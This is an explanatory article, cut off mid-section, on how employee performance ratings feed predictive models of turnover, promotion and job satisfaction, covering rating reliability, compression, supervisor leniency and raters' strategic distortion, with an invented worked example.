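# Performance ratings as inputs to predictions of turnover, career progression and job satisfaction

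## How a performance rating becomes an input to a prediction

People analytics is the use of data on employees to describe, predict or guide decisions about them. It ranges from counting last year's resignations to building a statistical model that gives every employee a probability of leaving. It often uses performance ratings, which are scores or categories that someone, usually a supervisor, gives to an employee's work over a period, most often a year. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) notes that analysts commonly use ratings to predict career progression, turnover and job satisfaction. Ratings are attractive for this purpose because many large employers already hold years of them, in numerical form, for nearly every employee.

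*Driving business value through people analytics* (Bottesch, Schwenke and colleagues, 2025) treats HR analytics, workforce analytics, talent analytics and human capital analytics as much the same field. It traces the idea to the 1960s, when accountants tried to show the value of a firm's employees in its financial reports. The name "people analytics" became common only in the early 2000s, helped by a Google department of that name. The methods have changed more than the aim. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the field long relied on correlations and simple regressions, then began using machine learning around the 2010s. In machine learning, a computer fits a predictive rule to past examples.

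### The rating cycle

A typical cycle starts with a self-review, in which the employee writes down what she did during the year and often scores herself. Her supervisor then gives a provisional rating. Some employers also ask colleagues to rate her, and they usually call this 360-degree feedback when it includes her superiors, peers and subordinates.

Next, many firms hold a calibration meeting, where managers compare their ratings and adjust some of them before they become final. A manager who gave six of eight people the top score will probably have to defend that to managers who gave it to one. The final score then goes into the personnel system, the supervisor tells the employee, and the employer uses the score when setting pay and choosing whom to promote. If the system stores only the final score, an analyst cannot later tell whether a 3 was the supervisor's original rating or a 4 that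 was lowered in the meeting.

Firms vary a good deal around this pattern. Huang and colleagues obtained records from 2010 to 2014 from a mid-sized professional service firm in China that relied heavily on ratings by colleagues. Each year, every employee anonymously rated everyone in the department, including the department head and themselves, on 30 dimensions. The data record these scores as one average per rater, on a scale from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to rank in the top half of those at the same level in the department and meet requirements on attendance, academic qualifications, project experience and tenure.

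The firm's records held 7,778 ratings of one person by another in one year, each an average of 30 judgements. Huang and colleagues modelled promotions after reducing these data to just 426 rows, one per employee per year, each with a single rating figure.

### Kinds of rating

The simplest performance rating is one overall score, say from 1 to 5, with a phrase attached to each value ("meets expectations"). Some employers instead score several dimensions, such as quality of work and cooperation, and average them. When many colleagues rate an employee, the spread of their scores is informative as well as the average. An analyst who keeps only the average can't distinguish an employee whom everyone scores at 6 from one who gets equal numbers of 9s and 3s.

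A potential rating is a forecast of how well an employee would do in a more senior job, and employers record it separately from current performance. Many combine the two in a nine-box grid, which has three levels of each. The box names vary by firm, but these are typical.

| | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High potential** | Puzzle | Rising talent | Future leader |
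| **Medium potential** | Inconsistent | Core employee | Strong performer |
| **Low potential** | Poor fit | Steady contributor | Trusted specialist |

Managers use the grid of performance and potential ratings to decide who gets training, a stretch assignment or a place on the list of successors for a senior post. An analyst can also feed these ratings into a model, but a potential rating is already a manager's prediction. If the model predicts promotions, the analyst is using managers' guesses about who will rise to predict a decision that the same managers may help to make.

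### One record, from review to prediction

Ruth Adler, an invented employee, handles claims at an insurer with 4,000 staff. The insurer rates each employee's performance on five dimensions, from 1 to 5, and averages the scores. It wants to predict voluntary turnover, meaning departures that employees choose, excluding dismissals, layoffs and retirements.

The analyst first picks a snapshot date, here 31 March 2025, and bases the prediction only on information on file by that day. The analyst can use Ruth's 2024 review, which became final in February 2025, but not a warning her supervisor wrote in July 2025, because nobody making a forecast in March would have had it.

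The analyst uses the file to build features, the variables the model uses to make its prediction. Three of Ruth's features come directly from ratings: her latest score, the change since the year before, and her rank within her team. The analyst can calculate the rank with the measure used by Huang and colleagues, which runs from 0 for the lowest-rated person to 1 for the highest. The employee who is $k$-th from the bottom in a group of $n$ gets $(k-1)/(n-1)$. Ruth was third from the bottom in a team of nine, so her rank is 2/8, or 0.25.

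The analyst then needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Here the label is 1 if the employee quit in the twelve months after the snapshot and 0 if not. Ruth stayed, so her label is 0. The analyst chooses how long that window is and how to treat someone whom the firm dismissed partway through it.

| Ruth's record | Snapshot of 31 March 2025 | Snapshot of 31 March 2026 |
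|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Change since the year before | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Rank within team | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Quit within twelve months | 0 | not yet known |

By April 2026 the analyst has a complete row like Ruth's first one for everybody who worked there on the first snapshot date. The analyst puts 1,000 of the 4,000 rows aside as test data and fits the model to the other 3,000, the training data. One of the simplest suitable models is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

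$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{change} + b_2 \times \text{rank}$$

Training means finding the weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ under which the recorded outcomes are most probable. The computer maximises the sum, over all training rows, of $y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$, where $y$ is the label. If candidate weights give Ruth a 25% chance of quitting, her row adds $\ln 0.75$, about −0.29, because she stayed. If she had quit, it would have added $\ln 0.25$, about −1.39. Confident wrong predictions lower the sum the most, so the search moves away from weights that produce them.

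Suppose the search ends at $z = -1.2 - 0.8 \times \text{change} - 1.2 \times \text{rank}$. Ruth and these numbers are invented. Whether well-rated people quit less is an empirical question, and the sign could go the other way. Ruth's first row gives $z = -1.1$ and a 25% probability of quitting. Her staying is consistent with the model, since three in four people with such a row should stay.

The analyst applies the fixed weights to the 1,000 test rows and compares the predictions with what happened. This test is needed because a model with enough features can fit coincidences in its training rows, such as two people called Martin quitting, and then predict badly for new people. The share of correct predictions is not enough to judge the model, since one that predicts "nobody quits" is right most of the time.

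If the results satisfy the employer, the analyst runs the model on current employees. Ruth's row from March 2026 gives $z = -1.96$, and her predicted chance of quitting falls to 12%. Both figures are calculated from scores that supervisors gave to her and the eight other people in her team, without any information about her intentions.

Working models have many more columns. Qin and colleagues describe one that combined performance appraisals with employees' profiles and reporting lines to model both turnover and career progression. Working models also often use more flexible fitting methods than logistic regression. Nosratabadi, Khayer Zahed and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Models and Employee Lifecycle Management*, reviewed 23 studies and found random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, among the most used and best performing. But the table of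 features and labels looks much the same whichever method the analyst picks.

### Three outcomes, and two places for a rating

Changing the last row of Ruth's record lets the same features serve a different prediction. Employers want to forecast voluntary turnover because replacing people costs money and a warning may leave time to persuade someone to stay. They want to forecast promotion so that they can prepare candidates for senior posts before the posts become vacant, and job satisfaction so that they can find discontent between staff surveys or among people who never answer them.

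Seven of the 23 studies that Nosratabadi and colleagues reviewed dealt with employees leaving, more than with any other stage of employment. Resignations are easy to study because the personnel system records each one with a date. Job satisfaction is harder to measure because the data has to come from employees' survey answers, and if the survey was anonymous, the analyst cannot match those answers to employees' records.

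In all three cases the rating is a feature, but it can also be the label. If Ruth's employer asks who will get a top rating next year, next year's rating is the outcome, and the analyst predicts it from data such as her past ratings and training record. Qin and colleagues survey both kinds of work, including models that forecast performance.

The effect of an unfair rating depends on whether the model uses the rating as a feature (an input) or as the label (the outcome it learns to predict). Suppose Ruth's supervisor scored her half a point too low. If the rating is a feature, the model receives a wrong number about Ruth, but the analyst still checks the prediction against the fact that she did not quit. If the rating is the label, training treats the low score as the correct answer, and a model that reproduced her supervisor's harshness exactly would be counted as fully accurate. Testing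 would not reveal the error either, because the same supervisors produced the labels in the test data. Systematic error in the recorded outcome that a model learns from is called label bias.

A rating can help determine a promotion as well as predict it. At the Chinese firm, employees needed a rating in the top half to be promoted. If a model predicts promotions well from ratings at such a firm, part of its accuracy comes from the promotion rules.

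### How many employers use such models

Nobody independent of the software vendors appears to have measured this. The surveys that exist ask about something broader or something adjacent.

SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources, as did 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, and talent management was among the areas with the least adoption. SHRM published no figure for predicting turnover, and a respondent whose firm runs a logistic regression like Ruth's may not think of it as AI.

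SHRM's *The Use of People Analytics in Human Resources*, from about 2023, surveyed only people whose organisations already used people analytics. Of the human-resources professionals, 82% said that their organisation applied it to retention and turnover. But 77% of organisations were at the lowest two levels of a four-level scale, which cover reporting past figures and looking for relationships between variables. Only 4% had reached the top level, the first to include prediction, so few of the employers studying turnover were forecasting it.

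*State of People Analytics 2025-26* (2025), produced by the trade publisher HR.com with vendor sponsorship, has the only recent figure specific to prediction. In its survey, 17% of respondents said their organisation used AI to predict workforce outcomes such as attrition, performance and risk. A larger share, 37%, often or always used people analytics to forecast talent needs or risks, but that could include a spreadsheet projection of hiring gaps. The 17% is a rough indication at best, because the survey had 201 respondents and its sponsors sell analytics. The survey also does not show how many of the models use ratings. Most likely, a minority of employers run such models, with large firms over-represented, but the evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

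Surveys report much higher figures for algorithmic management, software that takes over or supports a manager's tasks. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, based on a survey of more than 6,000 managers, reports that 90% of American managers said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The survey covered 15 uses, from scheduling shifts to keeping a performance leaderboard, but did not include forecasting who will quit, be promoted or be satisfied. Employees report less algorithmic management than managers do. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on the EU agency's 2024 survey of working conditions, reports that 19% of employees said a computer program monitored their performance. An employer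 can use such a program's output in a rating, or enter it directly into a predictive model alongside the rating.

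## What a rating measures, and how much of it is noise

Ruth Adler's score of 3.4 for 2024 depended on her work, but also on who judged it and on some luck. Researchers often write a rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true performance} + \text{rater's habits} + \text{chance}$$

True performance is how well the employee did the job that year, expressed on the rating scale. The rater's habits are whatever the same rater would repeat next time, such as leniency (a tendency to give higher ratings than the work warrants) or a lasting fondness for one employee. Chance is anything that would not recur, such as a complaint that arrived on the morning of the review.

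*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* divides ratings more finely, into general performance, performance on particular dimensions, effects of the individual rater, effects of the rater's position (supervisor, colleague or subordinate) and random error. For most jobs, nobody can observe true performance directly and subtract it from the score, so researchers instead ask a second person to rate the same employees.

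### Interrater reliability

Interrater reliability is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same employees, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Suppose the first supervisor's score is $X_1 = T + E_1$ and the second's is $X_2 = T + E_2$, where $T$ is true performance and each $E$ combines that rater's habits with chance. If the errors have nothing to do with $T$ or with each other, the two scores have only $T$ in common. When both sets of scores have the same spread, their correlation is then

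$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

A reliability of .65 means that 65% of the variance in ratings comes from differences in performance and 35% from raters and chance. The square root of the reliability, here about .81, is the correlation between a rating and true performance.

This assumes that the two raters' errors are independent. If both supervisors dislike the same accent, or decide their scores together, their shared error raises the correlation and looks like true performance. High reliability therefore shows that raters agree, but their ratings may still be inaccurate.

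For many years, the standard estimate of interrater reliability for supervisors' ratings was .52. It came from a 1996 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined 40 samples with a total of 14,650 employees. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defended the figure against critics in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52*, noting that other estimates from 1980 to 1997 ranged from .45 to .60. Shen later co-authored *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 132 samples and produced a higher estimate of .65.

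Differences in method probably explain part of the rise. Most of the people behind the 1996 figure came from one study in which nearly 10,000 supervisors were rated, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a weighting that stops large samples from dominating. They also found that reliability was lower for managers (.57) than for everyone else (.68), so an average based mostly on ratings of supervisors would tend to come out low.

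*Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to distrust the older figures. Many of the earlier studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of someone less close to the work, such as a more senior leader. In the 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee, interrater reliability averaged .65. It was .67 when researchers collected the ratings for a study and .60 when the ratings came from an employer's appraisal system.

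Of these averages, .60 is the most relevant to a model built on personnel records, because supervisors gave the recorded scores when pay and promotion were at stake and may have had reasons to skew them. Even that figure may not apply well to a particular firm. Most employees have only one direct supervisor, so the samples that qualified probably come from somewhat unusual workplaces. Zhou and colleagues advise against using any overall average and recommend figures for the specific job or employer.

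An employee's self-review is a poor substitute for a second rater. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 115 samples and 37,752 people, reports a correlation of .22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings.

### What a reliability of .65 does to one score

Suppose that ratings at Ruth's insurer average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a colleague of hers, Tom, gets 4.4. He is two standard deviations above average. Some people with scores that high did outstanding work, and others did good work and had a generous supervisor or a lucky year. The best estimate of true performance therefore lies closer to the average:

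$$\hat{T} = \bar{X} + r\,(X - \bar{X})$$

With $r = .65$, Tom's estimated performance is $0.65 \times 2 = 1.3$ standard deviations of the ratings above average, or 4.12 on the scale. Ruth's rating of 3.4 is below average, so her estimate is slightly higher, at 3.47. If Tom were a manager, with a reliability of .57, his estimate would be only 1.14 standard deviations above average.

The estimate of 4.12 is still quite uncertain. If performance and rating errors both follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people rated 4.4 have a true performance between 3.93 and 4.31. Under the same assumptions, when one employee's rating is a full standard deviation above another's, there is about a one in six chance that the lower-rated person did the better work.

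Averaging ratings from several people is more reliable than using one person's rating, because their separate errors partly cancel out. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one supervisor's rating has a reliability of .52, the average of two has .68 and the average of three .76. The Chinese firm that Huang and colleagues studied had about 18 ratings per employee per year. A single colleague's rating is less reliable than a supervisor's, at roughly .42 on the 1996 figures, but the average of 18 would reach .93 if the colleagues' errors were independent. That assumption is doubtful where the colleagues are competing for the same promotions.

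### Is disagreement between raters error?

The calculations so far treat everything particular to one rater as error. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this is right. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2022) set out both positions in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*.

In 2000 Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones argued that interrater reliability is the only appropriate measure for correcting correlations that involve ratings. They attributed differences between raters to leniency, passing moods, random mistakes and halo, the tendency to let a general impression affect the rating on every dimension. In their view, an employer who wants to know about performance should treat all of these differences as error.

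Schmidt and his co-authors were responding to Murphy and DeShon, who had argued that nobody had justified treating all differences between raters as error. Raters in different positions see different work. One supervisor may see an employee deal with clients, while another sees the same employee manage logistics. If the employee is good with clients but mediocre at logistics, the two ratings will differ even though both supervisors are right.

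Shen and colleagues accept that this might happen and still prefer the shared part. They argue that employers select staff for the good of the organisation, so they should care about the part of the judgement that any two supervisors would have in common. This is a claim about what an employer should want to predict, and it would hold even if every supervisor perfectly observed a different aspect of the job.

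In two samples of supervisors' ratings, with 392 and 342 rated employees, Jackson and colleagues attributed at least 27% of the variance to employees' general performance and at least 49% to effects involving the rater. Separate dimensions, such as teamwork and communication, accounted for only 1% to 11%. At those minimums, the meaningful share of the variance is 27% if the rater effects are all noise, and about 43% if a third of the rater variance reflects real differences in the work each rater saw.

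Dimensions account for only a small share of the variation in ratings. Ruth's insurer scores five dimensions, but an analyst who enters all five as features probably has something closer to one overall impression recorded five times. The psychologist Edward Thorndike complained in 1920 that raters could not judge a person's qualities independently of one another.

Some evidence favours Murphy and DeShon. When two raters watch the same person at the same time, as often happens in fields such as health care and occupational safety, Burke and colleagues provisionally put reliability at about .8. Agreement is higher in these designs, as we would expect if some ordinary disagreement came from raters seeing different work. But highly trained raters in standardised exercises still make well-documented mistakes, so some of the disagreement must be error. Jackson and colleagues conclude that part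 of the rater variance is probably meaningful, but nobody has measured how large a part, because rating systems seldom record what each rater had the chance to observe. The argument continued in *Same as it ever was* (Sackett, Putka and Hoffman, 2024), which offers a clarification of where the predictable variance in ratings comes from.

In people analytics, whether one supervisor's private opinion counts as noise depends on how the analyst uses the rating. If the analyst uses ratings as the label and tells managers that the model predicts performance, that opinion is contamination. In a model of who will quit, the rating is a feature, and the opinion could be useful. Ruth's supervisor influences her raise and her daily life whether or not his view of her is accurate, and she may leave because of it.

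### Compression, and what ratings go with in six firms

Agreement between raters is of little use if they all give nearly everyone the same score. Ratings are compressed when they crowd into a few values, so that different performances get the same score. *Subjective performance evaluations and employee careers* (Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, 2017) provides the broadest evidence on compression, drawing on personnel records from six large companies. Most earlier work had used a single firm, and the economists wanted to know which findings held across firms.

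The records in the 2012 working paper cover about 91,000 employees and 320,000 yearly ratings. The only company named is Fokker, a Dutch aircraft manufacturer that went bankrupt in 1996. Frederiksen and colleagues analysed its blue-collar and white-collar workers separately because they had different pay rules. The last column of the table, calculated from their distributions of ratings, gives the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the same workforce are identical.

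| Workforce | Years | Scale | Share of ratings on the three commonest values | Chance that two ratings match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US service firm, managers | 1969–88 | 1–5 | 99% | 38% |
| US corporation, white-collar | 1989–93 | 18 levels | 67% | 18% |
| Fokker, blue-collar | 1987–96 | 1–6 | 97% | 37% |
| Fokker, white-collar | 1987–96 | 1–5 | 99% | 68% |
| Italian bank, male non-managers | 1990–95 | 2–6 | 97% | 37% |
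| European pharmaceutical firm | 2007–11 | 1–5 | 97% | 42% |
| European service firm | 2004–09 | 1–5 | 97% | 41% |

Typically, more than 95% of ratings fall on three values, usually towards the top of the scale. Supervisors at the US service firm gave fewer than 1% of managers a 1 or a 2. Ratings cluster on longer scales too. The US corporation offered 18 levels, and supervisors put 93% of their ratings on six of them. At Fokker, 81% of white-collar ratings were a 3. Even if two supervisors agreed perfectly on such ratings, an analyst would learn almost nothing about which of the employees rated 3 did better work.

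The same score also means different things for different people in the same company. Average ratings rose with experience at the Italian bank but fell at the US service firm, from 4.33 for managers in their first ten years of work to 3.83 for those with more than thirty. Frederiksen and colleagues think it more likely that supervisors compare people with others at a similar stage than that experience improves performance at one company and worsens it at the other. They therefore treat each rating as a noisy ranking within a peer group of similar experience, education and demographics, and they adjusted the ratings for these characteristics before relating them to anything else. The adjustment removes average differences between women and men, so the results that follow cannot show whether those differences were fair.

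After this adjustment, an employee's rating one year predicted the next year's rating well, with a correlation nearly always above .4 and typically above .6. For ratings three or four years apart, the correlation was usually between .1 and .4. Ratings were more stable for more experienced employees in every workforce.

This stability is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because an employee often has the same supervisor two years running, and the supervisor's rating habits carry over along with the employee's ability. The later fading could come from changes in people's performance or from a change of supervisor.

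Better-rated employees earned more in all six firms. The correlation between the rating and total pay was typically above .2 and never above .4, and it was higher among experienced staff. In most of the firms, base pay correlated more strongly with current and past ratings than with future ones, as expected if good ratings lead to lasting raises. Bonuses tended to follow the current year's rating.

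Higher ratings also went with promotion at every firm, with correlations from .05 to .13. These correlations look small partly because promotion is a yes-or-no event that happens to few people in a given year. Frederiksen and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions, the method in Ruth's example. At the European service firm, one more unit of adjusted rating multiplied the odds of promotion by 1.54, which would raise an employee's chance from the firm's average of 12% to about 17%. The multiplier ranged from 1.20 at the US corporation, where a unit is one step on a much longer scale, to 3.69 at the US service firm. Once the regression included the current rating, the previous year's rating added little in most firms.

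**Leaving.** Well-rated people were less likely to leave. Only the pharmaceutical firm and the European service firm recorded whether a departure was a quit or a dismissal:

| | Pharmaceutical firm | European service firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who quit each year | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Employees dismissed each year | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Correlation of rating with quitting | −.029 | −.037 |
| Correlation of rating with dismissal | −.083 | −.040 |

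Ratings were more strongly associated with dismissals than with quits, most clearly at the pharmaceutical firm. Ratings would therefore seem more useful in a model trained on all departures than in a model of voluntary turnover, because the first model would also be predicting dismissals. At the European service firm, one more unit of adjusted rating multiplied the odds of leaving for any reason by 0.66, which would lower an average employee's risk from 5.9% a year to about 4.0%.

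These patterns are impressively consistent across firms that differ in country, industry and decade. Frederiksen and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings contain important information about performance. But employers use ratings to decide on raises, promotions and dismissals, so ratings would correlate with all of these even if supervisors assigned them at random. Quits are better evidence because the employee decides, though a bad rating can itself drive a good worker away. To settle whether ratings follow performance, researchers need a measure of performance that does not come from the rater.

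### Generous raters or good managers?

Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2020), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, had such a measure, at least for teams. They studied a Scandinavian service firm with about 13,000 employees and several hundred branches, using records from 2004 to 2014. Both these records and those of the European service firm above start in 2004 and show 11 job levels, so the two firms are probably the same, and the two studies should not count as wholly independent evidence. In the branches, the manager or a deputy usually gave each employee one overall rating a year.

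Their first task was to separate the supervisor's contribution from the employee's. A supervisor with high average ratings may simply have strong staff. But over ten years many employees changed supervisors, and each supervisor rated a changing group of people. This makes it possible to fit

$$\text{rating}_{it} = a_i + s_j + \text{controls} + e_{it}$$

where $a_i$ is the usual level of employee $i$ under any supervisor, $s_j$ is what supervisor $j$ adds for everybody, and $e_{it}$ is what remains in year $t$. Suppose Ruth moves to a new supervisor and her rating rises by 0.6. If the others who make the same move also gain about 0.6, the method credits the supervisor. If Ruth alone gains, the change goes into the remainder.

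Each $s_j$ is estimated from a limited number of ratings, so some supervisors look generous by luck. Frederiksen and colleagues corrected for this, in part by splitting the data and estimating each supervisor's effect separately in each half, so that a fluke in one half would not carry over to the other. The approach still assumes that people do not change supervisors just when their performance is changing. If the firm tended to send improving employees to particular managers, the improvement would show up in those managers' estimated effects.

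The same employee got a rating about 30% higher under a high-rating supervisor, enough to turn a 3 ("meets expectations") into a 4 ("exceeds expectations"). *Your supervisor's personality impacts you forever* (2020), Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange's summary of their published article, reports that a single year under a supervisor at the 90th percentile of generosity, rather than the 10th, raises an employee's lifetime earnings at the firm by 6% to 12% of one year's earnings. (The main text of a 2018 draft has 8% to 16%, a range that still circulates.) For someone who earns $50,000 a year, the gain is $3,000 to $6,000 in total, spread over later years, because the higher pay persists for a while and promotion becomes more likely.

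In Frederiksen and colleagues' model, ratings can differ between supervisors for two reasons. Some supervisors may be lenient, caring more about being kind than about being truthful. Others may be better managers, who make it easier for their staff to do good work. The model also allows the firm to know a lot or a little about which supervisors are which.

The higher pay of a high rater's staff could result from good management or from leniency that the firm had failed to notice. But leniency alone gives no reason for a team to perform better, and teams under high raters did better on branch financial results and other objective indicators. High raters also earned more themselves, which suggests that the firm valued them. Their employees' pay followed performance more closely, and those employees were more satisfied with their immediate supervisor and less likely to quit or change supervisors.

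The three economists conclude that supervisors who give high ratings are, in part, better managers, and that the firm only partly knows who they are. If it knew exactly, they reason, employees would not benefit so much from being assigned to one manager instead of another. The advantage was smaller under long-serving supervisors, whom the firm had had more time to learn about.

The phrase "in part" comes from the published abstract. The 2018 draft attributed the differences "primarily" to managerial ability, but the more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The link between high ratings and good team results rules out generosity as the only explanation, but it does not establish how much of the 30% is leniency and how much is skill. Some of the link could also run the other way, if a branch in a prosperous town hits its targets and its manager then rates everyone well. The evidence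 also comes from a single firm, with a highly educated workforce and a reputation as a good employer.

An analyst can correct for lenient supervisors by subtracting each supervisor's average from the scores, or by using rank within the team, as Ruth's record does. Either step removes leniency, but it also removes whatever a good manager added to the whole team's work. The fifth-best person in an excellent branch then looks the same as the fifth-best in a poor branch of the same size. Frederiksen and colleagues object to grading on a curve for the same reason, and would rather see firms train supervisors to rate well. Ruth's rank of 0.25 shows where she stood among nine colleagues under one supervisor, but not whether the team was strong or weak.

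## Why raters distort ratings on purpose

Ruth Adler's supervisor has his own interests when he reviews her. He has to tell her the score in person, and it affects her raise. If she resigns, he has to find and train a replacement. Strategic distortion means shifting a rating to serve the rater's own aims, such as getting someone promoted, keeping a worker or avoiding conflict.

Deliberate distortion is worse for a predictive model than random error, which is unrelated to what later happens to the employee. A rater who shifts a score on purpose is often thinking about pay, promotion or a possible resignation, so the error is related to the outcomes the analyst wants to predict.

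### Supervisors who inflate

Some of the evidence comes from interviews with executives about appraisals, for which the standard reference is a 1987 article by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* cites it as finding that supervisors say they inflate, deflate or otherwise manipulate ratings to achieve personal goals. Managers commonly say they inflate ratings to avoid a confrontation, protect a working relationship, or keep a bad year out of a permanent file. Berger (2011), in *Compensation, Performance and Selection*, adds that a supervisor may raise weak employees' scores to look like a good leader. A supervisor who is unsure who did better may also prefer to pay everyone the same, for fear of underpaying somebody who deserved more.

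Gioia and Longenecker (1994), in *Delving into the Dark Side*, found that executives strongly believed politics could also sway the ratings they themselves received, through personal connections, reputation and a superior's agenda.

Interviews show that these motives exist, but not how much they change ratings. Jawahar and Williams (1997) found that ratings used for administrative decisions were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings meant for employees' development, according to slides from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (UTC, 2021). At Ruth's insurer, where the standard deviation is 0.4, that would be about 0.13 points. Inflation makes a model's predictions worse when supervisors raise some ratings more than others. If every supervisor added 0.13 to every rating, the differences between employees would stay the same and the model would predict just as well.

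Berger, Harbring and Sliwka ran a laboratory experiment that rules out honest mistakes, because the supervisors saw exactly how much each worker had produced. Each supervisor oversaw three workers who counted the sevens in blocks of random numbers, and graded each worker from 1 (best) to 5 after every round. A grade of 1 paid the worker €10 and a grade of 5 paid nothing, at no cost to the supervisor. The supervisors gave a 1 or a 2 in 82% of their grades, and about 60% of the worst performers got one of those grades. Supervisors who behaved altruistically in separate games with money gave their groups about €3.40 more per round than selfish supervisors did.

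In real firms, supervisors rarely know output so exactly. *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011), a field study, found that managers gave more lenient and more compressed ratings when information about employees was hard to gather, and also when they had strong relationships with the people they rated. Both results make sense if managers want to spare themselves effort and discomfort, since finding out who did what takes time and a low score is harder to give to someone close.

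An analyst should therefore expect the least informative ratings from supervisors who see little of their staff. A row of identical 4s from a manager whose team works at another site may mean only that the manager didn't check how each person was doing. It's less clear that such ratings harm performance. Berger counts Bol's study among several that give some indication that compression is associated with lower later performance, but Huang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that leniency and compression do not necessarily damage performance.

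Inflating a rating to keep a worker creates a more awkward problem. The invented model cut Ruth's predicted chance of quitting partly because her score had risen between her two reviews. Suppose her supervisor had heard that she was looking for another job and increased her score to get her a better raise. Then the model lowered its estimate of her risk because her supervisor thought the risk was high. If many supervisors do this, the training data will contain well-rated people who quit soon after their ratings rose, and the estimated link between ratings and quitting will weaken or even reverse.

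### Deflation and favourites

A supervisor who wants to dismiss someone needs a file that supports the decision, and may lower the person's ratings to create one. This would appear as a sudden fall after years of steady ratings, followed within months by the dismissal, but a real collapse in someone's work would look the same in the data. At the European pharmaceutical firm in the six-firm study, ratings were more strongly related to dismissals than to quits. Some of that relationship could come from supervisors who lowered ratings after deciding to dismiss someone, but it's impossible to tell from the records how much.

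The same rater may inflate some employees' ratings and deflate others'. Wang, Wong and Kwong found that raters with a goal in mind did this depending on how well each employee performed, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). Subtracting a supervisor's average rating to remove leniency would not correct these distortions, because the upward and downward shifts can cancel out in the average even when every individual score is wrong.

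In an experiment described in the magazine Strategic Finance, raters adjusted their scores to support a promotion. The researchers asked 120 MBA students to play a store manager rating two sales associates, one excellent at selling and the other better suited to the vacant post of assistant manager. Half of the students knew before rating that they would have to promote one of the two. Under each condition, some students gave only an overall rating, and others also scored each performance measure. Among students who knew about the promotion, those who gave only an overall rating scored the associate better suited to the post higher than those who also scored each measure. Among students who did not know, overall scores were the same under both rating systems.

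Some of the students did this deliberately, to justify the promotion later. Others seem to have done it without noticing, because the coming decision drew their attention to the skills needed for promotion. Either way, the rating predicts the promotion because the rater had the promotion in mind when giving it.

Favouritism is harder to prove, because outsiders seldom know what rating a favourite deserved. Sales jobs offer a partial check, because sales figures do not come from the evaluator. Takahashi, Owan and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Incentives and Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, used records of individual sales representatives at a large Japanese car sales company and linked evaluators' biases to lower job satisfaction and more quits. But they also found that ratings followed sales less closely where hard-to-measure tasks contributed more to the business. A fair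 supervisor would rate that way too, so a gap between sales and ratings is not by itself a sign of favouritism.

### Colleagues who want the same promotion

Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, warned that any system driven by colleagues' input could be "gamed" in the long run. Huang and colleagues looked for gaming among the 153 employees of the Chinese professional service firm described earlier. Promotion there required a top-half rating within one's level, so a colleague at the same level was a much more serious rival if they had already met the firm's objective requirements, such as project experience and tenure.

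Nobody knows what rating each employee truly deserved, so Huang and colleagues compared two groups of raters instead. They fitted this regression to 7,346 ratings:

$$R_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Peer}_{ijt} + \beta_2\,\text{Qual}_{jt} + \beta_3\,(\text{Peer}_{ijt} \times \text{Qual}_{jt}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $R_{ijt}$ is the rating, from 0 to 10, that rater $i$ gave employee $j$ in year $t$. Peer is 1 if the two were at the same level and 0 otherwise. Qual is 1 if the employee had met the objective requirements. The controls include level, department, year and a separate baseline for each rated employee, which removes lasting differences in how good people were.

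Huang and colleagues reason that if raters were honest, meeting the requirements should change an employee's ratings by the same amount whoever gives them, so $\beta_3$ should be zero. They estimated $\beta_1 = 0.436$, $\beta_2 = 0.165$ and $\beta_3 = -0.493$ (standard error 0.079). The table shows the sums of these estimates, with the rating that a non-peer gives an employee who has not yet qualified set to zero.

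| | Employee not yet qualified | Employee qualified | Change on qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from a non-peer | 0 | +0.165 | +0.165 |
| Rating from a peer | +0.436 | +0.108 | −0.328 |

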